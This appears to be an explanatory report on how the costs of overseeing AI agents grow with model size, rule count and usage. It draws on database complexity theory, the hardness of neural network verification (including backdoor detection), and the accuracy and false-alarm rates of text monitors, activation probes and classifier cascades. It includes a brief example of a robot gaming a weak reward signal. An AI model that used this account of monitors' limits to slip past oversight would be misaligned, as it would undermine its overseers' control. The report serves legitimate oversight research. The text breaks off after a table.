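# Which inputs to hold fixed when estimating the cost of overseeing AI systems

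## What does it mean to hold an input fixed?

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does, in training or in use, against what it should do. People do some of this checking and leave the rest to other AI systems and ordinary software, and all of it takes computation, working hours and money. How fast these costs grow matters to companies that run AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor) and to governments that may require the checking. Every estimate of that growth depends on the choice of which quantities can grow and which stay constant. Holding an input fixed means treating it as a constant, so the estimate doesn't show how costs would change if that input changed.

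### An example with three inputs

Suppose a company runs an AI agent for the public. It checks the agent with a text monitor, which is a second language model that reads the agent's output and flags violations of the company's rules. People then review some of the sessions. The example uses round figures to make the multiplication easy.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1,000,000 a day |
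| Length of a session | 50,000 tokens |
| Rules | 100 |
| Size of the agent | 200 billion active parameters |
| Size of the text monitor | 20 billion active parameters |
| Real incidents | 1 per 100,000 sessions |
| Human review | 10 minutes per reviewed session |

Tokens are the word fragments that language models process and produce. Active parameters are the numbers inside a model used to process each token, and the computation per token is roughly proportional to how many there are. Each day's sessions total 50 billion tokens, and about ten of those sessions contain a real incident. Having people review every session would take ten million minutes a day, a full shift for more than 20,000 reviewers.

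Someone at the company now warns that oversight will soon cost ten times as much. That could be right, depending on which input grew.

If the company replaced the agent with one that has 2 trillion active parameters, the monitor would still read 50 billion tokens a day with 20 billion parameters, so it would perform as much computation as before. Reviewers would work the same hours, provided the new agent wrote sessions of the same length and broke the rules as often. The agent would perform ten times as much computation, so monitoring would fall from roughly a tenth of the agent's computation to a hundredth. Monitoring would take ten times as much computation only if the company decided that a larger agent needs a proportionally larger monitor.

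The rule book may instead be growing from 100 rules to 1,000. The monitor's computation rises tenfold if it reads each session once per rule, but much less if it checks all the rules in a single reading. Human time rises only to the extent that the new rules lead to more flagged sessions.

If customers are instead about to start ten million sessions a day, the monitor's computation will rise tenfold. Human time will also rise tenfold if people review a constant share of sessions, but an auditor who reviews a random sample of constant size will spend the same amount of time as before.

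This report distinguishes three inputs, M, R and V. M is the size of the overseen model in parameters. Capability often rises with M but is a separate quantity. R is the size of the rule set, measured by the number and length of the rules or by the length of a formal specification. V is the number of conversations or agent sessions in a period. "Ten times as much" is clear only when the writer says which input grows tenfold and what happens to the other two.

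The speaker also has to say which unit the input is measured in. Computation, human time and money are different resources, and a total in money doesn't show which one is running short. If the price of computing halves, the company pays half as much to run a monitor, even though the monitor performs the same number of operations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that human oversight, by contrast, "is, and will continue to be, expensive". It proposes giving most of the checking to cheaper AI judges, which use computation instead of human time and can cover vastly more inputs with some loss of accuracy.

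### Where the term "scalable oversight" comes from

Much of the research on these costs is called scalable oversight, a name that doesn't specify what the oversight is supposed to scale with. The research began with the problem of getting good behaviour out of a "limited oversight budget". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used that phrase and gave the example of a robot that learns to clean an office. Its designers would like to score each attempt by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on such a signal may learn to do things that the detailed inspection would have penalised.

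Amodei and colleagues proposed to study this with a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but the experimenters judge it on all of them. The agent can learn to predict the missing rewards from evidence that is easier to get, and in one version it can ask for the reward on the episodes it would learn most from. As a first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes and measuring whether the agent learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw every reward.

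In this set-up, the human evaluator gets the right answer given enough time, but the volume of work grows with the number of episodes. Evaluating a constant 10% of episodes cuts the cost by a factor of ten, but ten times as many episodes still need ten times as many evaluations. To stay within a fixed budget, the fraction evaluated has to shrink as training gets longer.

The term later acquired a second meaning. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) present this definition alongside the 2016 one in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In the 2022 definition, the quantity that grows is capability, so a single session can be too hard to judge however much time the reviewer has. Debate, in which two AI systems argue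 before a weaker judge, is a response to this problem.

Later authors often attribute the new meaning to the old paper. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the 2016 authors with the question of how to supervise systems that are too capable for the evaluator to assess. Even Bodkin and colleagues, who quote both definitions correctly, elsewhere cite the 2016 paper for the worry that AI will produce output beyond human comprehension.

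The volume of an AI system's actions can be a problem for oversight even when people can judge each one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes, for the sake of argument, that new techniques will let people determine whether any given action of a very powerful model is acceptable, and concludes that doing this for every action would still cost too much. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. Their evidence comes from leading open-source AI projects, where code output has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. This is good evidence about code review, but it bears less directly on a company with a million customer sessions a day, where people were never going to read most of the text.

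### Data, expression and combined complexity

Database theorists resolved a similar confusion around 1980. A query is a question put to a database in a formal language, and by 1979 theorists had results on how hard it is to answer queries in two such languages. For first-order logic, the basis of the commercial language SQL, the problem was PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The known algorithms take exponential time. For fixpoint logic, the problem could be solved in polynomial time, which is manageable. But fixpoint logic can express everything that first-order logic can, and more, so the results made queries look easier to answer in the more expressive language.

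The two results held different inputs fixed. *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages* (Vardi, 1982) distinguishes three measures. Data complexity is how the computing resources needed grow with the size of the database when the query is fixed. Expression complexity is how they grow with the length of the query when the database is fixed. Combined complexity lets both vary. Fixpoint logic is at least as hard as first-order logic on each measure, so the paradox disappears when both languages are compared on the same one. The polynomial-time figure for fixpoint logic was its data complexity, while its expression complexity is exponential time.

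In the lecture *Database Queries*, Vardi later explained the idea with a riddle about which of two inputs is harder. A typical input consists of a database of size 10<sup>9</sup> and a query of size 100. Doubling the database gives an input of size 2·10<sup>9</sup> + 100, while doubling the query gives one of size 10<sup>9</sup> + 200. Standard complexity theory counts only the total size, so it treats the first as nearly twice as large as the original and the second as hardly larger. Yet doubling the query can add far more difficulty than doubling the database. In practice, either part may stay fixed. Census analysts put many different queries to data that stay the same for ten years, while a trading firm runs one query repeatedly against prices that change from moment to moment.

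A small query illustrates all three measures. A table records which pairs of employees in a firm have exchanged email, and the query checks whether any three employees have all exchanged email with one another. A simple program uses three nested loops, one for each person. With n employees, it tries n<sup>3</sup> triples and looks up three pairs for each.

Data complexity measures how the work grows when the question stays fixed and the firm grows. At 1,000 employees the program tries a billion triples, and at 2,000 it tries eight billion. Doubling the data multiplies the work by eight, which is polynomial growth. *Query Complexity* (2013), from a database course at the University of Washington, counts the steps in the same way for a more involved query with four variables and gets n<sup>4</sup>.

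Expression complexity is how the work grows as the question gets longer while the firm stays at 1,000 employees. A question about a group of four requires checking 10<sup>12</sup> combinations, and one about a group of five requires 10<sup>15</sup>. Each extra person in the question multiplies the work by a thousand, so the work grows exponentially.

In combined complexity, both the firm's size, n, and the group's size, k, can vary, and the number of combinations is n<sup>k</sup>. Going from three people in a firm of 1,000 to six people in a firm of 2,000 doubles each input and multiplies the number of combinations by 64 billion.

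The program was the same throughout. Koutris measures the running time of the general version of this algorithm in the same three ways in *The Computational Complexity of Relational Queries*, and finds that it is polynomial when the query is fixed and exponential otherwise. The gap is very wide for first-order queries in general. Dziembowski (1996) gives their expression and combined complexity as PSPACE-complete and their data complexity as AC<sup>0</sup> in *The Fixpoint Bounded-Variable Queries are PSPACE-Complete*. Koutris notes that AC<sup>0</sup> is too small a class to include even the problem of telling whether a string has an even number of ones.

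### When the fixed input sits in the exponent

Most database researchers settled on data complexity because queries are short and databases are huge. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1997), in *On the Complexity of Database Queries*, objected that this made the subject look easier than it was. The known algorithms took time n<sup>q</sup>, where n is the size of the database and q the size of the query. That is polynomial for any fixed q, but n is typically so large that even a small q puts the computation out of reach. They also rejected combined complexity, because it treats a symbol of the query just like a symbol of the data. They wanted to know when the exponent of n can be kept constant, whatever the query.

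That property is called fixed-parameter tractability. A problem has it if an algorithm solves the problem in time f(k)·n<sup>c</sup>, where n is the size of the input, k is some other number that describes the instance (the parameter), f is any computable function and c is a constant. The function f may grow very quickly, but the exponent c cannot depend on k.

Suppose k is 10 and n is 1,000. Then 2<sup>k</sup>·n is about a million, and n<sup>k</sup> is 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish the first in a millisecond and the second in about 30 trillion years. Both expressions are polynomials in n when k is constant, so describing each problem as "polynomial for fixed k" would be true but would hide this difference in running time.

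*Parameterized Algorithms*, a textbook by Cygan and colleagues, gives an example of the better kind of algorithm. A doorman knows which pairs among 1,000 guests will fight if both come in, and he wants to prevent every fight by turning away at most ten people. There are about 2.6·10<sup>23</sup> sets of ten guests, too many to check. Instead, he picks any pair who will fight. One of the two has to stay outside, so he has two options to explore, each using one refusal. He then does the same with another remaining pair. After ten rounds he has no refusals left, so he has explored at most 2<sup>10</sup> branches, each needing one pass over the guest list and the list of fights. The textbook puts the total at about ten million operations, which take a fraction of a second on a laptop. The running time still has an exponential part, but it now depends on the number of refusals and not on the number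 of guests.

Nobody knows a similar trick for the email query. Finding k employees who have all emailed each other is the clique problem, a standard benchmark of difficulty. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis used it to show that even conjunctive queries, the simplest kind in common use, are W[1]-hard when the parameter is the size of the query. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also yield one for finding a clique of size k. Researchers know of no such algorithm for clique, so they think W[1]-hard problems are unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable, though Marx (2021), in *Complexity of parameterized problems*, stresses that this rests on an unproven hypothesis. For fixpoint logic, however, Vardi had already proved in 1982 that some queries can be answered in time n<sup>k</sup> but not in time n<sup>k−1</sup>.

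The choice of parameter still matters a great deal, because the same question can become feasible to answer when a different quantity is small. Suppose that no employee has exchanged email with more than 20 others. The program can then take each employee in turn and search only among that person's contacts. For a graph in which nobody has more than Δ contacts, *Parameterized Algorithms* gives a running time of 2<sup>Δ</sup>·Δ<sup>2</sup>·n. With Δ = 20 and n = 1,000, that is around 4·10<sup>11</sup> steps, which is heavy but feasible.

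The form of the query can also reduce the number of lookups. Suppose we want a chain of ten employees in which each has exchanged email with the next, and the same person may appear twice. The program only has to store who could be at the current link, so each new link takes at most n<sup>2</sup> lookups, and the whole chain takes about ten million. Vardi concludes more generally that the critical parameter is the number of variables a query needs at once, much more than the query's length. A chain of ten needs only two variables, while a clique of ten, written in the obvious way, needs ten.

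### Rules as the query, sessions as the data

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis applied the same distinction to model checking, in which an engineer asks whether a program satisfies a specification, for instance that it never deletes a file before the user has confirmed. The specification is short, like a query, and the program is large, like a database. For programs with finitely many states and specifications in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, an algorithm from 1985 runs in time exponential in the length of the specification and linear in the size of the program. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable, with the length of the specification as the parameter. This also means that the number of rules affects the running time differently from their length. Checking 100 separate short rules one at a time takes a hundred times as long as checking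 one, but checking a single specification as long as all of them together could take exponentially longer.

In overseeing an AI agent, the rules likewise correspond to the query and the logged sessions to the data. The company's input is 50 billion tokens a day plus 100 rules, an even greater imbalance than in Vardi's riddle. The claim that monitoring cost grows linearly with use is about data complexity, and it holds for the company's current rule book.

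The overseen model can enter this scheme in different ways. In neural network verification, which aims to prove that no input leads the network to break a rule, the model is the data being examined. M is then the size of the database, and V does not appear. For a text monitor, the model only produces the data. V then sets the size of the database, and M has no effect unless a larger model writes longer or stranger sessions. A growth rate in M found for verification therefore does not apply to text monitoring.

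The content of a rule can still make the cost grow faster than V. If every rule concerns one session at a time, the monitor handles the sessions separately and the cost is proportional to V. But a rule might say that no two sessions may promise the same appointment to different customers. A naive check compares every pair of sessions, so a million sessions require about 500 billion comparisons, and ten times as many sessions require about a hundred times as many comparisons. Software can avoid nearly all of them by sorting the sessions by appointment. There is no similarly convenient way to sort sessions for a rule that no two may give contradictory advice.

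The practice of tracking which inputs are held fixed carries over from database theory more than the theorems do. Those theorems concern exact answers to questions with a precise meaning. A rule in ordinary language, such as "do not mislead the user", has no such meaning, and a text monitor that applies it answers quickly but is sometimes wrong. A W[1]-hardness result therefore limits how little the company could spend and still be certain of the answer, but it does not set a minimum for what the company has to spend on its monitor.

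A cost estimate also depends on several quantities that M, R and V leave out and that published estimates often do not state. One is the length of each session. If sessions grow from 50,000 tokens to 500,000, the monitor reads ten times as much even though M, R and V have not changed. Another is the base rate, the share of sessions that contain a real violation, which is 1 in 100,000 in the example. A third is the strength of the guarantee. Showing that no session can ever break a rule has a different cost from showing, at a stated level of confidence, that few sessions do.

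Some theoretical work lists all its inputs. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much communication AI agents and people need to agree closely enough on what is wanted. It uses separate symbols for the number of tasks, the number of agents, the permitted error and the required confidence. For agents with limited computing power, it finds that the cost can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, the number of agents and the size of the space of possible tasks. Readers can see which quantity drives which part of the cost, even if they dispute whether this kind of agreement is the right model of alignment. A statement describes a regime if it gives the inputs that vary and how the cost grows with each, as in "linear in V, with 100 rules, the present monitor and sessions of 50,000 tokens". "Ten times as much" does not describe a regime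 because it gives neither.

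## What does it cost to prove that a model never breaks a rule?

A proof that an agent never breaks a rule would be the strongest guarantee an overseer could have, because it would cover the agent's answers to prompts nobody has sent yet as well as the text it has already written, which is all a text monitor checks. The company would need one proof per rule for each version of the model, however large V became, so the cost depends on the model, the form of the rule and the range of inputs the proof has to cover.

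Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) give a standard statement of the neural network verification problem in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. A network turns a list of d numbers into another list of numbers. Linear inequalities define a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, and the problem is to determine whether every input in the first set leads to an output in the second. For a network that advises pilots, the inputs might be all situations in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and the allowed outputs might be every piece of advice except "carry on". Because the input set contains infinitely many points, no number of tests can prove that the network always gives an allowed output.

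### Cutting the input space into regions

Most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, in which case the ReLU is active, or zero otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. We can then check whether any input with that pattern of activity breaks the rule by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. But for n ReLUs, there could be as many as 2<sup>n</sup> patterns to check.

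When a network has few inputs, far fewer patterns occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each pair of input values is a point on a plane. Each ReLU switches on or off across a straight line, and the lines cut the plane into regions within which the same ReLUs are active. Three ReLUs have eight conceivable patterns, but three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions. With d inputs the lines become hyperplanes, and n of them make at most about n<sup>d</sup>/d! regions when n is much larger than d. A verifier can solve a linear program in every region.

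Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that breaks a rule is NP-complete. Running the network on a violating input is enough to confirm the violation. To show that finding such an input is hard, they translated 3-SAT into a verification problem. The task in 3-SAT is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause of a formula, where each clause has three options and at least one must hold. Each variable becomes an input of the network. A few ReLUs per clause output 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails, and a final node adds up these outputs. The total can equal the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution. Because the inputs are real numbers, further ReLUs force each one to lie very close to 0 or 1.

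A fast verifier would therefore also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and nobody knows of one. But a longer puzzle has more variables and more clauses, so the network gets more inputs and more ReLUs, and the total in the rule changes too. Because these all change together, the argument is about combined complexity, in Vardi's terms. It doesn't show how the cost grows if the network gets larger while its inputs and the rule stay the same.

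### Fixing the number of inputs

Ferlez and Shoukry answered that question for two kinds of network. For a shallow network, with one hidden layer of n ReLUs, they give an algorithm that visits the regions one by one. Its running time grows as n<sup>d+2</sup> times the time needed to solve a linear program, where d is the number of inputs. That is polynomial in n when d, the input set and the allowed outputs are fixed. They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the smallest value within each of several groups of linear functions and output the largest of these. Both algorithms take time exponential in d, so the results are consistent with that of Katz and colleagues.

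Leaving out the constant factor, the region count is n<sup>d</sup>, where n is the number of neurons and d is the number of inputs. At n = 1,000 and d = 5, it is 10<sup>15</sup>. Doubling the neurons multiplies the count by 32, while adding one input multiplies it by 1,000. (With the exact bound on the number of regions, the factors are about 32 and 166.) In a network this shallow, doubling the neurons also doubles the number of parameters, M, so doubling M increases the region count much less than adding one input does.

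Ferlez and Shoukry warn that a network's size is a poor guide to what it can express. In some deep networks, the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Rewriting such a network as a two-level lattice would take exponentially more neurons, and the result would be easy to verify only relative to its size.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give strong evidence that no algorithm can remove d from the exponent the way the doorman's method removed the number of refusals. They study positivity, the question of whether a network outputs a positive number for any input. Even with one hidden layer, positivity is W[1]-hard when the parameter is d. Their proof turns a version of the clique problem into a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to the size of the clique.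 They also prove a lower bound that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the conjecture is true, every algorithm for positivity has a worst-case running time with an exponent proportional to d, so visiting all the regions is essentially the best anyone can do.

A different question about the same network can be much easier. A network is injective if no two inputs give the same output. With one hidden layer, an earlier algorithm decides this in time (d + 1)<sup>d</sup> multiplied by a fixed power of n, so injectivity is fixed-parameter tractable. Going from five inputs to six multiplies the first factor by about 15, from 7,776 to 117,649, however many neurons the network has. Froese and colleagues show that with two or more hidden layers, injectivity is also hard in d.

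Adding layers can make the proof harder still. With h hidden layers of n neurons each, the region count can reach the order of n<sup>hd</sup>, so a second hidden layer raises the count in the example from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup>. Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow. The polynomial growth that Ferlez and Shoukry found therefore doesn't carry over to deep networks in general. A growth rate "in M" is also ambiguous, because developers can add parameters by widening the layers, which raises the base n, or by adding layers, which raises the exponent.

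### Rules that are harder to state

All the rules so far have had the form "for every input, the output is allowed". Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that some rules that look quite different are equally hard to check. Monotonicity requires, for instance, that a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Non-interference requires that the output not depend on a secret part of the input. An engineer can check non-interference by giving two copies of the network the same public inputs and different secrets, then testing whether their outputs can ever differ. For ReLU networks, checking either rule is co-NP-complete. For problems in co-NP, a single counterexample refutes the claim that the rule always holds, but a proof of the claim may be very long.

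Proving a property becomes harder when it alternates between "there is" and "for every". For example, a network contains a backdoor if there is some pattern that forces a certain label for every input carrying it. An obvious way to look for one is to try each possible pattern and use a verifier to check all the inputs that carry it. A patch of ten pixels with two possible values each needs 1,024 such checks, and a patch of a hundred pixels needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. Wurm proves that deciding whether a backdoor exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes each defined by assuming instant solutions to problems in the level below. Even with an instantaneous verifier for ordinary rules, an auditor could not settle the question in a polynomial number of calls unless the hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect.

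A rule can also refer to the network's own parameters, for example if it has to hold despite small faults in the memory that stores them. The verifier then has to multiply unknown weights by unknown signals. Wurm shows that this makes verification as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This is true even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time. The number and length of the rules are therefore an incomplete measure of R when the aim is a proof. Adding rules of the simplest form only adds more proofs of the same kind, but a single short rule with an extra alternation may need a much harder proof.

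### How large a network can verifiers handle?

An annual competition measures what verifiers can do in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of thirteen tools. Each problem consists of a network, a rule and a time limit, and the tool has to return either a proof or a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks vary widely in size and in the number of inputs:

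| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

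The last row is consistent with the theorems, even though an exponent of 150,000 would be hopeless, because the image problems have very small input sets. Most of them involve checking whether a slight change to one picture can change its label. For each ReLU, the verifier calculates a range that must contain the ReLU's weighted sum for every input in the set. If the range doesn't include zero, the ReLU is always on or always off for that set, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases only for the others. A larger input set leaves more ReLUs undecided. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on a collision-avoidance network by proving that its advice stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of a given situation. For one of their test points, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at a radius of 0.1. The network, the number of inputs and the type of rule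 were the same, so an estimate also has to state the size of the input set.

The ACAS Xu networks also show that a proof can take far less work in practice than in the worst case. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2·10<sup>90</sup> on/off patterns. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved one property for 41 of the 45 networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total. This took more than four and a half days of computing, and the attempts on the other four networks timed out. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in this family within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

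Another benchmark in the competition comes close to measuring the effect of M alone. It has three pairs of image classifiers. In each pair, one network is a wider version of the other, and both are tested on the same pictures with the same permitted changes. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 problems per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The share of problems that timed out was higher for the wider network in two pairs (14.3% versus 6.6%, and 4.0% versus 2.4%) and the same for both networks in the third (1.3%). Extra width can evidently make verification take longer, but two sizes per pair are too few to show a growth rate, and the wider network in each pair also learned a somewhat different function.

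Eight of the thirteen verification tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks use rounded numbers, so the answer can be wrong for cases very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that other software can check.

### Why a longer prompt is worse than a larger model

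The agent in the example has 200 billion active parameters, about 1,450 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Better verifiers and more hardware might narrow that gap. The length of the input is harder to overcome, because it can grow while M stays fixed. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 numbers, so a session of 50,000 tokens becomes an input of about 38 million numbers.

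Real prompts consist of whole tokens, so the set of possible sessions is finite and a verifier could in principle try them all. But with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the number of possible 50,000-token sequences has about 235,000 digits.

Language models are transformers, not plain ReLU networks, so the theorems above don't apply to them directly. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) obtained comparable results for transformer encoders, which read a text and return a verdict. They ask whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. For an idealised class of encoders and texts of any length, this problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Limiting the text length makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete if running time is measured against the limit itself. If running time is measured against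 the number of digits in the limit, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time method. Fixed-precision arithmetic, which real hardware uses, makes the problem decidable even without a length limit, but it is still NEXPTIME-hard for encoders with arbitrary position encodings.

A proof also needs a mathematical definition of the allowed outputs, which rules in ordinary language lack. The safeNLP benchmark shows one way to handle this for text. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns sentences into numbers, and a classifier with 4,000 parameters takes 30 numbers per sentence as input. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right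 label everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models, which is more modest than verifying the larger models themselves.

### Easy instances and weaker guarantees

A worst-case theorem means that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but the network a company wants to verify may not be one of them. Wurm makes this point about his own results. He also cites work by Soltanalian showing that, under a standard assumption, adding a little random noise to every weight doesn't make the problem easy on average. The hard cases are therefore not just a few unusual networks that a slight change would make easy to verify. Still, trained networks aren't random, and developers can train them to be easier to verify, though this reduces accuracy. One type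 of image classifier in the competition that was trained this way labels 84% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when the training aims at very small permitted changes to the picture, and 57% when it aims at changes four times as large.

The difficulty of a proof can even depend on how the network is written. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify, because more of its ReLUs are on for some inputs in the set and off for others.

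The theorems about transformer encoders apply only to methods that are both sound and complete, meaning that they never certify a false claim and never fail to certify a true one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes several weaker guarantees, the weakest of which are statistical and allow a stated margin of error. A verifier can also give up completeness by calculating a set that contains every possible output but may be larger than necessary. If the rule allows everything in the set, the model never breaks it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, searches briefly for counterexamples and then uses this method, without ever splitting a problem into cases. It found 544 proofs in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

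Another option is to shrink the input set until a proof becomes feasible for a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for the full GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's next-token prediction stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent a single prompt. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 54% of the prompts with one safety margin and 40% with a larger one. The larger margin was used because tests without it had found wrong certificates.

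The cost of guarantees of this kind depends on V again, because each one covers the neighbourhood of a single prompt and the company would need a new one for every session. The competition allows 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 picture. At that rate, a million sessions a day would require about 1,160 machines running around the clock, and the agent has more than 50,000 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-100 networks.

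## Does a larger model cost more to monitor?

Monitors cost far less than verifiers, though they provide no proof, and their cost depends on different things. Besides text monitors, companies use probes, small classifiers that take as input the agent's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token).

### Two cost formulas

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) estimates the marginal computation of both kinds of monitor, which is the computation each adds to the agent's own. It counts floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A text monitor with P parameters that reads L tokens takes about 2PL operations, because it uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. In the example, P is 20 billion and L is 50,000, so one session takes 2·10<sup>15</sup> operations. The same formula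 gives 2·10<sup>16</sup> for the agent, which has 200 billion active parameters, so the monitor adds 10% to the agent's computation.

The agent's size, M, doesn't appear in the monitor's formula. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In a 50,000-token session, that work can add substantially to the total for both models, so 10% is a rough figure.

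A probe needs far less computation than a text monitor. For each token, every layer of the agent produces H numbers, where H is the hidden size. The simplest probe multiplies each number from one layer by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes about 2H operations. An attention probe computes two such sums per token, one to score the token and one to determine how much that score counts towards the result for the whole text. Guan and colleagues put the total at 4LH + 5L operations for a session of L tokens. If the agent's hidden size is 16,384, a session takes about 3.3·10<sup>9</sup> operations, about 610,000 times fewer than the text monitor needs. This ratio is about P/(2H), so it doesn't depend on the length of the session.

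Probing a larger agent takes a little more computation, because H tends to rise with M. In a standard transformer, the number of parameters in a layer is proportional to H<sup>2</sup>, so an agent with ten times as many parameters and the same number of layers would have a hidden size about 3.2 times as large. The probe would then need about 10<sup>10</sup> operations per session, 3.2 times as many as before, while the agent's own computation would grow tenfold.

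Guan and colleagues applied their formulas to responses of about 440 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. A text monitor with 4 billion parameters took 3.4 trillion operations per response. A "rolling" probe, which averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens and reports the highest average, took 4.5 million operations, about 750,000 times fewer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reduction in computation, of six orders of magnitude, when probes were used to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm.

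These savings exist only if the probe reads the activations while the agent is producing them. An auditor who receives a transcript afterwards has to run it through the model again to recover the activations, which requires access to the model's parameters. For the company's agent, that takes another 2·10<sup>16</sup> operations per session, ten times as many as the text monitor uses. A probe is also fitted to one model's activations, so the company has to train a new one whenever it replaces the agent. Guan and colleagues used 20,000 labelled responses for each of their probes. This training is done once per model version, and the work involved doesn't grow with V.

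### How accurate is the cheaper check?

Text monitors were somewhat more accurate on complete responses. Guan and colleagues measured the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 0.996 for the best text monitor and 0.982 for the best probe.

That small gap can mean a large difference in false alarms. At one setting, a text monitor with 7 billion parameters and the rolling probe each caught 92.8% of the harmful responses, but the text monitor flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones and the probe flagged 6.8%. If those rates held for the company's million sessions a day, the text monitor would raise about 2,000 false alarms and the probe about 68,000. The test set had only 483 harmless responses, so the rates are based on 1 false alarm for the text monitor and 33 for the probe, and the true ratio could be quite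 different. The ranking also depended on the task. On responses that the model was still writing, the rolling probe flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones and the 4-billion-parameter text monitor flagged 5.8%. The probe also caught slightly fewer of the harmful ones (91% versus 95%).

The company's sessions are more than a hundred times as long as these responses, and probes are known to struggle with long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and they had to design new kinds of probe to fix this. Google now uses probes on live Gemini traffic. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites this work as a sign that simple probes are starting to enter production.

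### Cascades

Sending 68,000 flagged sessions a day to human reviewers would cost far more than the probe saves. Sending them to a text monitor costs much less. This arrangement, called a cascade, runs a cheap check on every session and passes only the doubtful ones to a more expensive check. If the cheap check costs a per session, the expensive one costs b, and the cheap one passes on a share e of sessions, then the average cost per session is a + eb. The cheap check can raise many false alarms, since each one only triggers another reading, but it must miss very little because the sessions it lets through aren't checked again.

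Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic moved to a cascade. Its classifiers are language models trained to recognise conversations that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers compared four systems, setting the computation of the oldest at 100:

| System | Relative computation | Share of live queries refused |
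|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

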